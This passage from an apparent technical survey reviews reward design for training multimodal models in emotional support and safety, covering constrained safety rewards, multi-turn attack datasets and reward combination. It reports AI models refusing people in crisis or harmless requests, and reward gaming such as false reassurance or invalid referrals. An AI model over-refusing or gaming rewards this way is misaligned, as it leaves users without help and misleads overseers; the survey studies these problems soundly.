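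One test of the reward model is whether its scores for separate remarks add up to the real ratings. The average squared error was 24.3 for the multimodal version and 25.0 for the text-only one, compared with 172.2 for the best earlier method, so nearly all of the improvement came from using o3-mini and very little from the faces and voices. Another test is whether remarks that made the listener look pleased get higher scores. They scored 0.012 higher with the multimodal labels and 0.001 lower with the text-only ones. The difference was 0.256 for a reward model trained directly on facial expressions, so the conversion to text keeps only a little of the listener's reaction.

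Crowd workers then compared replies from the trained versions of Llama-2 and several alternatives. The table shows the percentage of the time they credited each version with a given quality. It covers CANDOR and ESConv, a collection of conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. Each cell gives the figures for the original Llama-2, the text-only method and the multimodal method, in that order.

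| Quality | CANDOR | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling | 22.0 / 25.3 / 23.3 | 17.0 / 35.0 / 36.0 |
| Connection | 20.7 / 23.7 / 25.0 | 17.0 / 28.1 / 31.9 |
| Would talk to it again | 16.3 / 20.0 / 21.3 | 17.1 / 31.1 / 39.9 |
| Specific | 86.3 / 89.3 / 89.7 | 89.0 / 75.1 / 76.0 |
| Makes sense | 94.3 / 93.7 / 94.7 | 92.0 / 83.0 / 77.0 |

On CANDOR, the gains were modest and nothing important got worse. On ESConv, the emotional support dataset, workers were more than twice as willing to talk to the multimodal version again, but the share of its replies that made sense fell by 15 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 ESConv samples and one training run per method. But the reward came from a question about pleasant feelings, and a reward of that kind can make a model more likeable without training it to keep making sense.

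The total comes from a real rating, but o3-mini guesses how to divide it. Asking some participants to rewatch their calls and point out the moments that mattered would directly test this guess. The ratings also come from calls between two people. A personal story can make such a call warmer, but a model would have to make the story up.

### Pairing the user's mood with the facts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, add a reward for factual consistency to the one for emotion. Their text-only model can write down the facts of the situation, the user's needs, how the user probably views the situation, the resulting emotion and a strategy before it replies. Leaving out the terms that concern this reasoning, the reward for a conversation is

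R = λ_cog × (sum of R_cog over all turns) + λ_emo × (final emotional state − initial emotional state)

R_cog is a judge model's score for whether a reply is factually and logically consistent with the conversation so far, and each λ is a weight. For one of the omitted terms, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the user will react. The judge rewards that prediction if it is plausible and fits the chosen strategy.

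In the conversation about the savings, this should discourage a comforting but unsupported claim such as "your bank will refund you if anything goes wrong". It protects less against a falsehood that the user introduced. If the man says that the woman is an engineer working overseas, a reply that treats this as true is consistent with the context.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often replies were accurate on questions of fact in four settings.

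| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Before reinforcement learning | EmoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday emotional conversations | 73.4% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Technical help | 94.4% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Medical questions | 87.5% | 76.1% | 91.9% |
| Academic peer review | 83.8% | 78.9% | 86.7% |

The first stage of training, which used imitation to teach the model to reason about emotions, made it less accurate in every setting. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy above the original model's. The user's final emotional state in everyday conversations also improved, from 4.58 out of 5 with the original model to 4.86. A model can therefore become more comforting and more accurate in the same training run.

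The evidence for the fact reward, R_cog, is indirect because Zhang and colleagues report no test that removes it alone. They separately tested versions without the structured reasoning, the first stage and the predicted reactions. During training, a single model, gpt-5-mini, both played the user and judged the replies, and a language model also judged accuracy for the figures above. In a small blind comparison of 100 scenarios, EmoLLM had an average rank of about 1.5 out of three and the original model 2.5, but the rankings measured overall quality, not accuracy.

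They also trained the same Qwen3-8B with RLVER for comparison. In everyday emotional conversations, the RLVER version reached a satisfactory ending 91.1% of the time, against 88.7% for the untrained model and 92.1% for EmoLLM. The untrained model already did so well that there was little room to improve. The RLVER version's factual accuracy would have been more useful, since it would have shown whether training on mood alone makes a model less truthful, but the published accuracy results don't include it.

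## Safety rewards and the cost of refusing too much

A comforting, accurate reply can still help someone do harm, so developers often add a reward for safety. The simplest version lowers the score of any reply that contains harmful content. A model can avoid this penalty by refusing every request, so a better version also scores whether the model recognised a real danger and whether refusing was the right response.

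A harmless question and a harmless image can be dangerous in combination. In one test case reported in *CoSMo-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user wants to "use some money to buy something I need from him" and asks how to raise the subject politely. The picture shows a judge at his desk, which suggests a bribe. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the picture as attached by mistake and gave tips on buying things. The paper's own model produced reasoning that included the possibility of bribery. A scorer given only the text would have no basis for rating the second response higher.

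### A limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), Ji, Chen and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, adapting a text-only approach from *Safe RLHF* (2023). Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 30,000 pairs of replies to questions about images, in 20 categories of harm. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the dataset for training. Qwen2-VL-7B, an old model, gave unsafe replies to 3.6% of the dataset's harmful questions when it received only the text, and to 27.6% when it also received the images.

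Each pair of replies has two labels, one for which is more helpful and one for which is safer. With a single label, someone would have to decide whether a curt refusal is better than a detailed but risky answer, and the reward model would be trained on that decision without any record of the reason. Safety scores run from −3 to +3. Harmful replies get negative scores, bare refusals get 0 or 1, and replies that add warnings or guidance get 2 or 3.

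Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. After training on 5,000 pairs, the helpfulness model matched the labels 82.2% of the time and the harm model 54.5%, barely above chance. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

For a prompt x and a reply y, let R be the helpfulness score and C the harm score, which is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. The objective is to

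maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0

Training handles the limit with a multiplier, λ, which sets the price of harm. The policy tries to maximise

average R − λ × average C

and after each step the multiplier changes according to

new λ = λ + α × (average C − b)

where b is the permitted average harm, here 0, and α is a step size. If the policy breaks the limit, harm becomes more expensive. If it stays below the limit, harm becomes cheaper and helpfulness counts for more.

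Suppose λ is 0.8, α is 0.5 and the average harm score is 0.4. The new λ is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which is enough to reverse the order of these two invented replies:

| Reply | R | C | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer with one dangerous step | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Answer that leaves the step out | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.66 | 1.70 |

If the average harm then drops to −0.2, λ falls to 0.9.

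A fixed penalty keeps λ constant. With λ at 0.8, the reward would keep favouring the dangerous answer however much harm the policy caused. With λ at 5, it would encourage needless refusals, because a bare refusal with R = 0.2 and C = −0.6 would score 3.2, ahead of the safe and useful answer at 2.5. When Ji and colleagues tried fixed penalties on Qwen2-VL-7B, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the changing multiplier, the model beat its original version about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value of λ.

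The method still doesn't guarantee that every reply is safe. The objective sets a limit for each reply, but the multiplier responds to the average, so many very safe replies can offset a few dangerous ones. Ji and colleagues also cap λ, because training could otherwise collapse. With a cap of 0.85 in the example above, the dangerous answer would still score higher, at 1.725 to 1.670.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's, averaged over five test sets. A score of 50% would mean no change.

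| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The method's main achievement is that it improved both helpfulness and safety in all three models. The gains are smaller than the paper's headline figures of about 34% might suggest, because those figures are relative to 50%. LLaVA-1.6's helpfulness score of 67.1%, for instance, is 34.3% higher than 50%, which doesn't mean that a third of the harmful replies disappeared. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5 won 95.7% of safety comparisons when trained for safety alone and 57.9% when trained with the balanced method. The main results include no separate test of harmless requests, so any needless refusals would show up only as lower helpfulness scores.

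### Training safety alongside general ability

Ding and colleagues tried to keep models from forgetting safe behaviour when later training concentrates on difficult reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, their method, CoSMo-RL, uses reinforcement learning to build general ability. A second stage then mixes safety, values and general tasks, so that no later stage can overwrite the safety training. The training data include disguised harmful requests, in text and with images, and harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse.

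The reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

| Part | What it rewards | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual focus | Mentioning the important things in the image | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Helpfulness | Informative answers that take risk into account | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| Format | Putting the reasoning between the required tags | A text-matching rule |
| Task | Safety, values, knowledge or general quality, depending on the prompt | Three specialised judges, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B for general quality |

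The safety judge sorts replies into categories that include "safe", "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". The last category lets the reward penalise excessive caution directly, whereas Safe RLHF-V relies on the helpfulness score for this. Ding and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-72B both as the model they train and as the scorer for several parts of the reward, so the scorer may share the policy's blind spots.

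| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with images (MM-SafetyBench) | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| Harmless words and image that invite an unsafe reply (SIUO) | 38.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmless text that sounds dangerous (XSTest) | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| Multimodal reasoning, average of five tests | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3% | 74.9% |

The model more than doubled its score on SIUO, the source of the bribery question, and its reasoning also improved. But the results don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the supervised fine-tuning. The model's IF-Eval score fell by 11.4 points, which Ding and colleagues describe as no significant drop. That description is hard to accept, and they acknowledge elsewhere that safety and instruction-following were in tension.

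Needless refusals almost vanished on XSTest, but were more common on MSSBench, which divides its image-and-text pairs equally between safe and unsafe situations. The trained model, CoSMo-R1, correctly handled 55.3% of the unsafe situations, compared with 39.0% for GPT-4.1, but only 86.5% of the safe ones, compared with 99.2% for GPT-4.1. A text-only test can therefore miss excessive caution about images. Ding and colleagues also report that the helpfulness reward reduced unnecessary refusals but did not eliminate them.

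They also removed parts of the design and measured accuracy on MSSBench again:

| Version | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 86.5% | 55.3% | 70.9% |
| Without visual focus | 89.2% | 38.5% | 63.8% |
| Without helpfulness | 94.2% | 44.0% | 69.1% |
| Without either | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| Images first, then text | 98.2% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Text first, then images | 96.0% | 32.0% | 64.0% |

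The averages make sense only if the "unsafe" column shows how often the model handled unsafe situations correctly, although the paper's discussion treats it as the rate of unsafe replies. On that reading, the two rewards together barely changed the average. They made the model more willing to answer, which helped in safe situations and hurt in unsafe ones. Training on images and text together, instead of one after the other, improved the model's ability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

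### Safety across several turns

A user can also spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MINT-Safe, a training set of 11,270 dialogues built for this problem. The dialogues average four turns and 1.5 images. One language model plans an attack, another plays the attacker and a third replies. Several judge models then check each dialogue, and it stays in the set only if all of them approve.

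Their training method, TAD-Align, starts with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples. Most are refusals of harmful requests, and the rest direct health and finance questions to a professional. GRPO follows, with eight attempts per prompt. A judge model, InternVL3-78B, scores each turn for helpfulness and safety in light of the whole dialogue, and the reward is

r = sum over turns of weight × (0.1 × helpfulness + safety)

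The weights favour turns where the policy is sometimes safe and sometimes not. For each turn, the method calculates

U = variance of the safety scores × exp(−average safety score)

and sets the turn's weight to exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all turns. Here is an invented dialogue with safety scores from 0 to 1:

| Turn | Safety scores in eight attempts | U | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1 | 0 | 0.316 |
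| 2 | Four 1s and four 0s | 0.152 | 0.368 |
| 3 | All 0 | 0 | 0.316 |

The second turn gets a little more weight. The third gets no extra weight, although the policy fails it every time. Zhu and colleagues argue that the exponential term handles such turns, but it multiplies a variance of zero. GRPO can't learn safer behaviour on that turn while every attempt gets the same score, which is a good reason to teach refusals before reinforcement learning. In their experiments, a model trained without that step often answered harmful questions even after recognising the intent behind them.

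The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SafeMT, a test with eight-turn dialogues. The first two columns give win rates against the original model, and the last gives the share of attacks that produced an unsafe reply.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 57.2% | 52.2% | 42.2% |
| TAD-Align | 63.2% | 58.2% | 28.1% |
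| TAD-Align, safety reward only | 20.8% | 54.1% | 30.0% |
| TAD-Align, equal weight for every turn | 27.4% | 53.5% | 29.5% |
| TAD-Align, weighting by minimum safety | 52.0% | 52.6% | 10.4% |

Safe RLHF-V, which learned from single questions, gave only modest protection in longer conversations. Rewarding safety alone made the model no safer than the full method and far less helpful, because it refused too much. The exact figures need caution, however. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 1 or 10 also reduced the helpfulness win rate to about 26%, which is odd and suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

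The version that concentrates on the least safe turn let through far fewer attacks than Zhu and colleagues' own weighting, which they prefer for its balance, and was still about as helpful as the original model. It looks like the better choice where one bad reply could do serious damage.

Needless refusals also fell. LLaVA-NeXT-7B refused 17.0% of harmless prompts on one test before training and 12.8% afterwards. Training on a different safety dataset, SPA-VL, instead raised the figure to 27.0%. General ability mostly held up. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on science questions fell from 81.8% to 81.1%, and its score on a test of multi-turn conversation rose from 52.4% to 60.0%.

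### When the user is in danger

All of MINT-Safe's dialogues simulate someone trying to extract harmful content, but a person who confides suicidal thoughts may use some of the same alarming words without asking for anything dangerous. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a text-only study, identified a cluster of 810 poor replies in simulated crises, nearly all from Llama. Of these, 98.4% were explicit refusals such as "I can't help with that." These refusals contain no harmful content, but they leave the person without an explanation or another source of help.

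Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found evidence that models refuse people in crisis partly through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests. They compared a model's internal activity on ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and calculated the direction that separated the two. They then removed that direction while the model replied to real posts about suicidal thoughts. In a separate condition, they left the model intact and gave it labels describing the post, along with a response protocol they developed with clinicians.

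The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on 388 Reddit posts, a sample chosen to include many that the model had refused to answer. A judge model checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the poster had disclosed, expressing stigma or giving false information.

| Condition | Refused | Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
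| Refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Labels and clinicians' protocol | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Removing refusals made the replies worse, so a reward that only penalised refusal could easily do the same. The protocol nearly eliminated both refusals and faults. Under it, the model should acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and connect the user with suitable support, with different instructions for three levels of concern. At the lowest level, the model should be empathetic without treating the conversation as a crisis.

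This is text-only evidence from prompting, not training, and nobody measured whether the replies helped the people who wrote the posts. Still, the protocol could supply criteria for a reward. Consider four possible replies to someone who says they want to die:

| Reply | Free of harmful content | Recognises the danger | Supports the person | Refers them to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No | No | No |
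| "That sounds so hard. I'm here for you." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A crisis-line number and nothing else | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the pain, asks about immediate danger, gives a local crisis line and keeps talking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reward for harmlessness alone gives all four replies the same score. If longer replies sometimes contain mistakes, the bare refusal will have the highest average. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a text benchmark for mental health, uses graded criteria that distinguish these cases. Empathy that doesn't address safety falls short. One of the benchmark's fullest descriptions includes a check for immediate risk, local crisis lines with contact details, a question about a crisis plan, and a follow-up.

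A reward for referrals must also check that they are correct, because otherwise a model could earn it by giving a telephone number that doesn't work. When Goel and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B only a label marking a post as concerning self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2% on posts from X. The errors included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

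The reward must also allow uncomfortable questions. A judge applying MultiMood's safety criterion could mark down a direct question about suicide as distressing, even though the clinicians' protocol calls for direct safety checks.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's "safe-completions" method comes close to a suitable reward. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, it multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

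reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and offering constructive alternatives. A bare refusal with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A supportive reply with scores of 1 and 0.8 gets 0.8, and a warm reply that includes seriously dangerous instructions gets 0. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues list crime, erotic content, hate speech and private data among their test topics, but not self-harm, so their results don't show how well the formula works in a crisis.

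OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated the model's output and advised on its behaviour. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to teach and test the model. Experts judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a reward based on one clinician's rating would be noisy. OpenAI doesn't say whether the guides served as a reward in reinforcement learning.

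OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) builds on safe-completions to address danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI trained the model to connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress, and reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It also checked for overreaction by giving the model short notes on earlier warning signs during everyday chats, and users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. These are internal tests, and OpenAI does not report the rate of safe responses before the 50% improvement.

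Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is more explicit about the training method. In December 2025, it said it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm. It wants Claude to respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals or people they trust. Anthropic also passes advice from ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, to its training team so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to engage. It hasn't published a formula or criteria detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce the reward.

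None of these accounts describes crisis training with speech, images or video, and a search found no such work from 2025 or 2026. Image-based safety datasets don't fill this gap. BeaverTails-V, for example, treats self-harm as a category of harmful content, which can teach a model what to withhold but not how to notice that the person asking is in danger. If someone says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice after a worrying message, the reward should penalise the model for ignoring the voice, but it should also penalise treating every shaking voice as an emergency.

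## Combining several rewards into one

To answer the user with the shaking voice well, the model has to notice the tremor, stay truthful, avoid needless alarm and sound kind. Designers can write a separate reward for each of these qualities, but GRPO normally ranks replies by a single number, so they also need a rule for combining the rewards. That rule determines which qualities the model can sacrifice to score higher on others.

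### What a weighted sum lets a model trade

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a reward and each w is its weight. Suppose a user shows the camera a dark, uneven mole and asks, "It's nothing, right?" One reward scores accuracy from 0 to 1 and another scores warmth.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Equal weights | Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
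| "That looks harmless, so please don't lose any sleep over it." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| "A photo can't rule out melanoma. See a doctor this week." | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, the false reassurance wins because its warmth makes up for its inaccuracy. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.6 reverses the order of this pair, but it only increases the warmth needed to offset an error. A gain of 0.15 in warmth still cancels a loss of 0.1 in accuracy. A vaguer reassurance that scored 0.4 for accuracy and 1.0 for warmth would have a combined score of 0.64 and win again.

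### Why the stated weights can mislead

Changing the weights may also do less than the designers expect. As with MultiMood's two equally weighted scores, influence also depends on how much each reward varies among the replies. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the exact relationship for GRPO:

effective weight = stated weight × (standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the total)

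Suppose the designers give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.3. Among the replies to one prompt, the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the warmth scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the weighted total has a standard deviation of √((0.7 × 0.05)² + (0.3 × 0.30)²), or about 0.097.

| Reward | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective weight |
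|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.36 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.93 |

The designers wanted accuracy to count more than twice as much as warmth, but on this prompt warmth counts 2.6 times as much as accuracy. The balance also shifts during training. Once the model sounds warm in every reply, the warmth scores vary less and accuracy gains influence, even though the reward weights stay the same.

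Rewards on different scales make the problem worse. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, gives an example with four replies and three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated across the replies (0.98). The third has a larger scale, and its variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total reward's variance.

### Normalising each reward separately

One remedy is to normalise the rewards before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then take the weighted sum:

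A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

A final normalisation over the whole training batch stops the advantages growing as designers add rewards.

Suppose honesty and warmth are each scored 0 or 1, and the first of two replies scores 0 on both. If the second scores 1 on only one of them, GRPO gives the replies advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If it scores 1 on both, GRPO gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so a reply that does well on both is reinforced more strongly. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, notes more generally that ordinary GRPO can't distinguish replies with the same weighted total, however different their separate scores are.

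GDPO still lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another, though. Liu and colleagues discuss three replies that each earn one point, the first two for one quality and the third for the other. With equal weights, GDPO would give all three replies an advantage of zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out. Liu and colleagues state instead that the advantages would be non-zero.

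In Liu and colleagues' text-only experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rates of correct formatting were 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format. GDPO had less of an advantage in Hu and colleagues' coding tests, where its average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the four model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

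Hu and colleagues' method scored higher than both at all four sizes. It keeps the ordinary weighted sum and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. This adjusts how strongly each group of replies affects training, but a reward on a large scale can still determine which reply in the group has the highest total.

Two speech dialogue projects already use GDPO: *SteerDuplex* (2026) and *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026), a model that listens and speaks at the same time. SteerablePlex plays a caller with a list of goals, so that developers can test other voice systems. Zheng and colleagues realised that if they rewarded the model for reaching the goals, it could blurt out the required words or talk over the other speaker to get more chances. So they added one reward for naturalness and four for turn-taking.

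After training, the model was less likely to interrupt when the other speaker paused (0.39, down from 0.64, on synthetic recordings). It also took slightly longer to respond and made fewer short listening sounds such as "mm-hm". Zheng and colleagues do not report a run with ordinary GRPO, so their results are stronger evidence for using several rewards than for GDPO itself.

Separate normalisation can amplify noise when a judge model supplies the scores. In the example with accuracy and warmth, GDPO would restore the intended ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. But the accuracy scores may have been close together because the replies were equally accurate. If the judge's scores for the same reply vary by about 0.05 between gradings, GDPO gives 70% of the weight to noise.

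Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO gives a reward extra weight on the prompts where it varies least, and that this matters mainly for continuous scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a text-only study, supports this concern. It found that training with noisy, finely graded rewards worked better without dividing by the standard deviation, while the division made little difference for exact right-or-wrong scores.

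Overlapping rewards create another distortion. Suppose honesty has a weight of 0.5, and empathy and comfort have 0.25 each. After normalisation, honesty contributes a standard deviation of 0.5. Empathy and comfort together contribute 0.35 if they vary independently, but 0.49 if their correlation is 0.9, which gives them almost as much influence as honesty. A designer who splits kindness into several similar criteria can increase its influence without meaning to.

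Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove overlap between rewards mathematically. In a maths task where two rewards were nearly identical, their correction gave the lower-weighted one a negative effect, and the model's score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Merging two rewards that measure the same thing is simpler and safer.

### When one reward should depend on another

Even well-balanced weights may not control which reward a model prioritises, because models tend to learn the easiest reward first. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a text-only model, to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a difficult maths competition. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. *Learn What's Left, Not What's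 Mastered* (2026) addresses the same problem by shifting weight away from rewards that the model already earns reliably.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate, which pays the length reward only when the answer is correct. In general, a gate on reward a that depends on reward b works like this:

gated a = a if b ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

| Training | Correct on AIME | Over the length limit |
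|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The ordinary length reward made the model less accurate than before training. With the gate and GDPO together, the model became more accurate and still exceeded the length limit far less often than before. In emotional dialogue, a warm tone is probably the easy reward, so rewarding warmth only when the facts are right might help similarly. But a gate in emotional dialogue usually has to rely on a judge, whereas software can check a maths answer exactly.

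### EchoChat's gates

*EchoChat* applies gates to spoken emotional support. The model, built on Kimi-Audio, writes out its reasoning in three stages before it speaks: what it hears, what the user probably feels and needs, and how to support them. In one example, a user says "Oh, fantastic!" about a neighbour's round-the-clock building work. The model identifies the stressed words and biting tone, infers that the user wants their annoyance acknowledged, and plans to do that before offering any advice.

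During reinforcement learning, a judge model scores the three stages from 0 to 5. The system divides by five to get s₁ for perception, s₂ for inference about the user's state and s₃ for the support strategy. The reasoning reward is

R_reasoning = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂g₁ + α₃s₃g₁g₂

where the α weights add up to 1. The gate g₁ is 1 if s₁ reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and g₂ does the same for s₂. Inference therefore earns credit only if perception was good enough, and strategy earns credit only if both earlier stages were.

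To illustrate the effect, suppose the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.6. Reply A misses the tremor in the user's voice and builds a thoughtful plan for someone who is relaxed. Reply B notices the tremor, but its later reasoning is less polished.

| Reply | Perception | Inference | Strategy | Plain average | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

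The plain average ranks A higher. With the gates, A keeps only its perception score, for a total of 0.4 / 3, while B keeps all its scores, so B ranks higher.

A separate reward covers what the user hears. EchoChat's response reward is a weighted average of the content score and the pass-or-fail check on vocal tone. The reward model behind it learned from about 200,000 examples, including deliberately dismissive replies, kind replies with the wrong strategy, and sympathetic words in an unsuitable voice. A third reward checks that the output has the required structure. The total is

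R = 0.5 × R_reasoning + 0.4 × R_response + 0.1 × R_format

The full system rarely uses this total, however. A single advantage for the whole output would penalise a good strategy for a bad voice, so EchoChat computes four advantages, one for each reasoning stage and one for the reply, and applies each only to the tokens in that part. It falls back on the weighted total when it can't find the boundaries between parts. Normalising each part separately also cancels the α weights, because multiplying every score for a stage by the same number leaves that stage's advantages unchanged.

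Gates can also discard useful information. Suppose the user's voice shakes because of the cold. Reply A is then right that the user is relaxed, but a judge that treats fear as the correct answer still gives it 0.4 for perception, and the gate removes the credit for two good later stages. Near the threshold, small errors in the perception score can change the reward sharply. If both later stages score 0.9, a perception score of 0.60 gives a reward of 0.80, and a score of 0.59 gives 0.20.

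Separate credit can make such a mistake worse. If three of four replies fail the first gate and the fourth passes both, the three get 0 for strategy. The fourth then gets a strategy advantage of +1.73 even if its strategy is weak, and the others get −0.58 even if theirs are excellent. If all four fail the first gate, the model learns nothing about inference or strategy from that prompt.

### What EchoChat's results show

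*EchoChat* tests the model on EchoEval, a set of 1,000 recordings by 20 professional actors. GPT-4o scored perception and reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the replies. All scores below are out of 10.

| Training | Perception | Reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4.88 | 5.46 | 7.96 |
| SFT with more attention to the audio | 6.81 | 6.75 | 8.64 |
| Then reasoning and format rewards, one shared advantage | 8.01 | 8.26 | 8.40 |
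| Then reasoning and format rewards, separate credit | 8.20 | 8.44 | 8.49 |
| Then response and format rewards | 7.87 | 7.30 | 9.23 |
| Then all three rewards, one shared advantage | 8.15 | 8.15 | 9.18 |
| Full system: all three rewards, separate credit | 8.23 | 8.43 | 9.26 |

Removing the reasoning reward barely changed the response score (9.23, compared with 9.26 for the full system) but lowered the reasoning score from 8.43 to 7.30. A good final reply therefore doesn't mean the reasoning before it was sound. Better reasoning doesn't guarantee better replies either. Rewarding only reasoning and format improved the reasoning but made the replies slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. The response scores are close to the maximum, though, so they may not reflect some real differences between the best versions.

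The largest single gain in perception came during SFT, before training used any reward. An additional training term made the model attend more to the audio while it generated the perception stage, which raised the perception score by 1.93 points. All the reinforcement learning that followed added 1.42 points.

A separate test measured how often errors carried over from one stage to the next. This happened in 21% of cases with the full system, 36% without the gates and 33% without separate credit. Correct perception led to correct reasoning 71% of the time with the gates and 60% without them. This is the best evidence for the gates, although it doesn't show that users would prefer the result.

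Three human annotators rated 120 multi-turn conversation samples, 20 from each of six models. EchoChat averaged 4.9 out of 5 for content and 4.7 for speech. Qwen3-Omni, the next best, got 4.5 and 4.6. With 20 samples per model, the difference in speech is too small to mean much. The annotators compared EchoChat only with other models, not with versions of itself, so their ratings can't show whether the gates helped.

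The automatic judges' scores also agreed well with human judgments, with rank correlations of 0.88 for perception, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.83 for responses. These come from a subset of EchoEval whose size the paper doesn't state. Agreement was lowest for reasoning, the part of the output the gates are supposed to improve.

None of EchoChat's rewards checks whether the reply is true. The content score covers support, coherence and fit with the situation, so a reply could pass every gate and still reassure the user about the mole. The training data also excludes messages that implied self-harm, so the gates are untested where a misheard voice could do the most damage.

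### How FACES multiplies its rewards

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, combine rewards for emotional support in a different way. Their model reads the conversation and looks at still frames, but doesn't hear the user's voice. Training uses a dataset built on MESC, the television-drama collection behind MultiMood. Each output gets five scores between 0 and 1:

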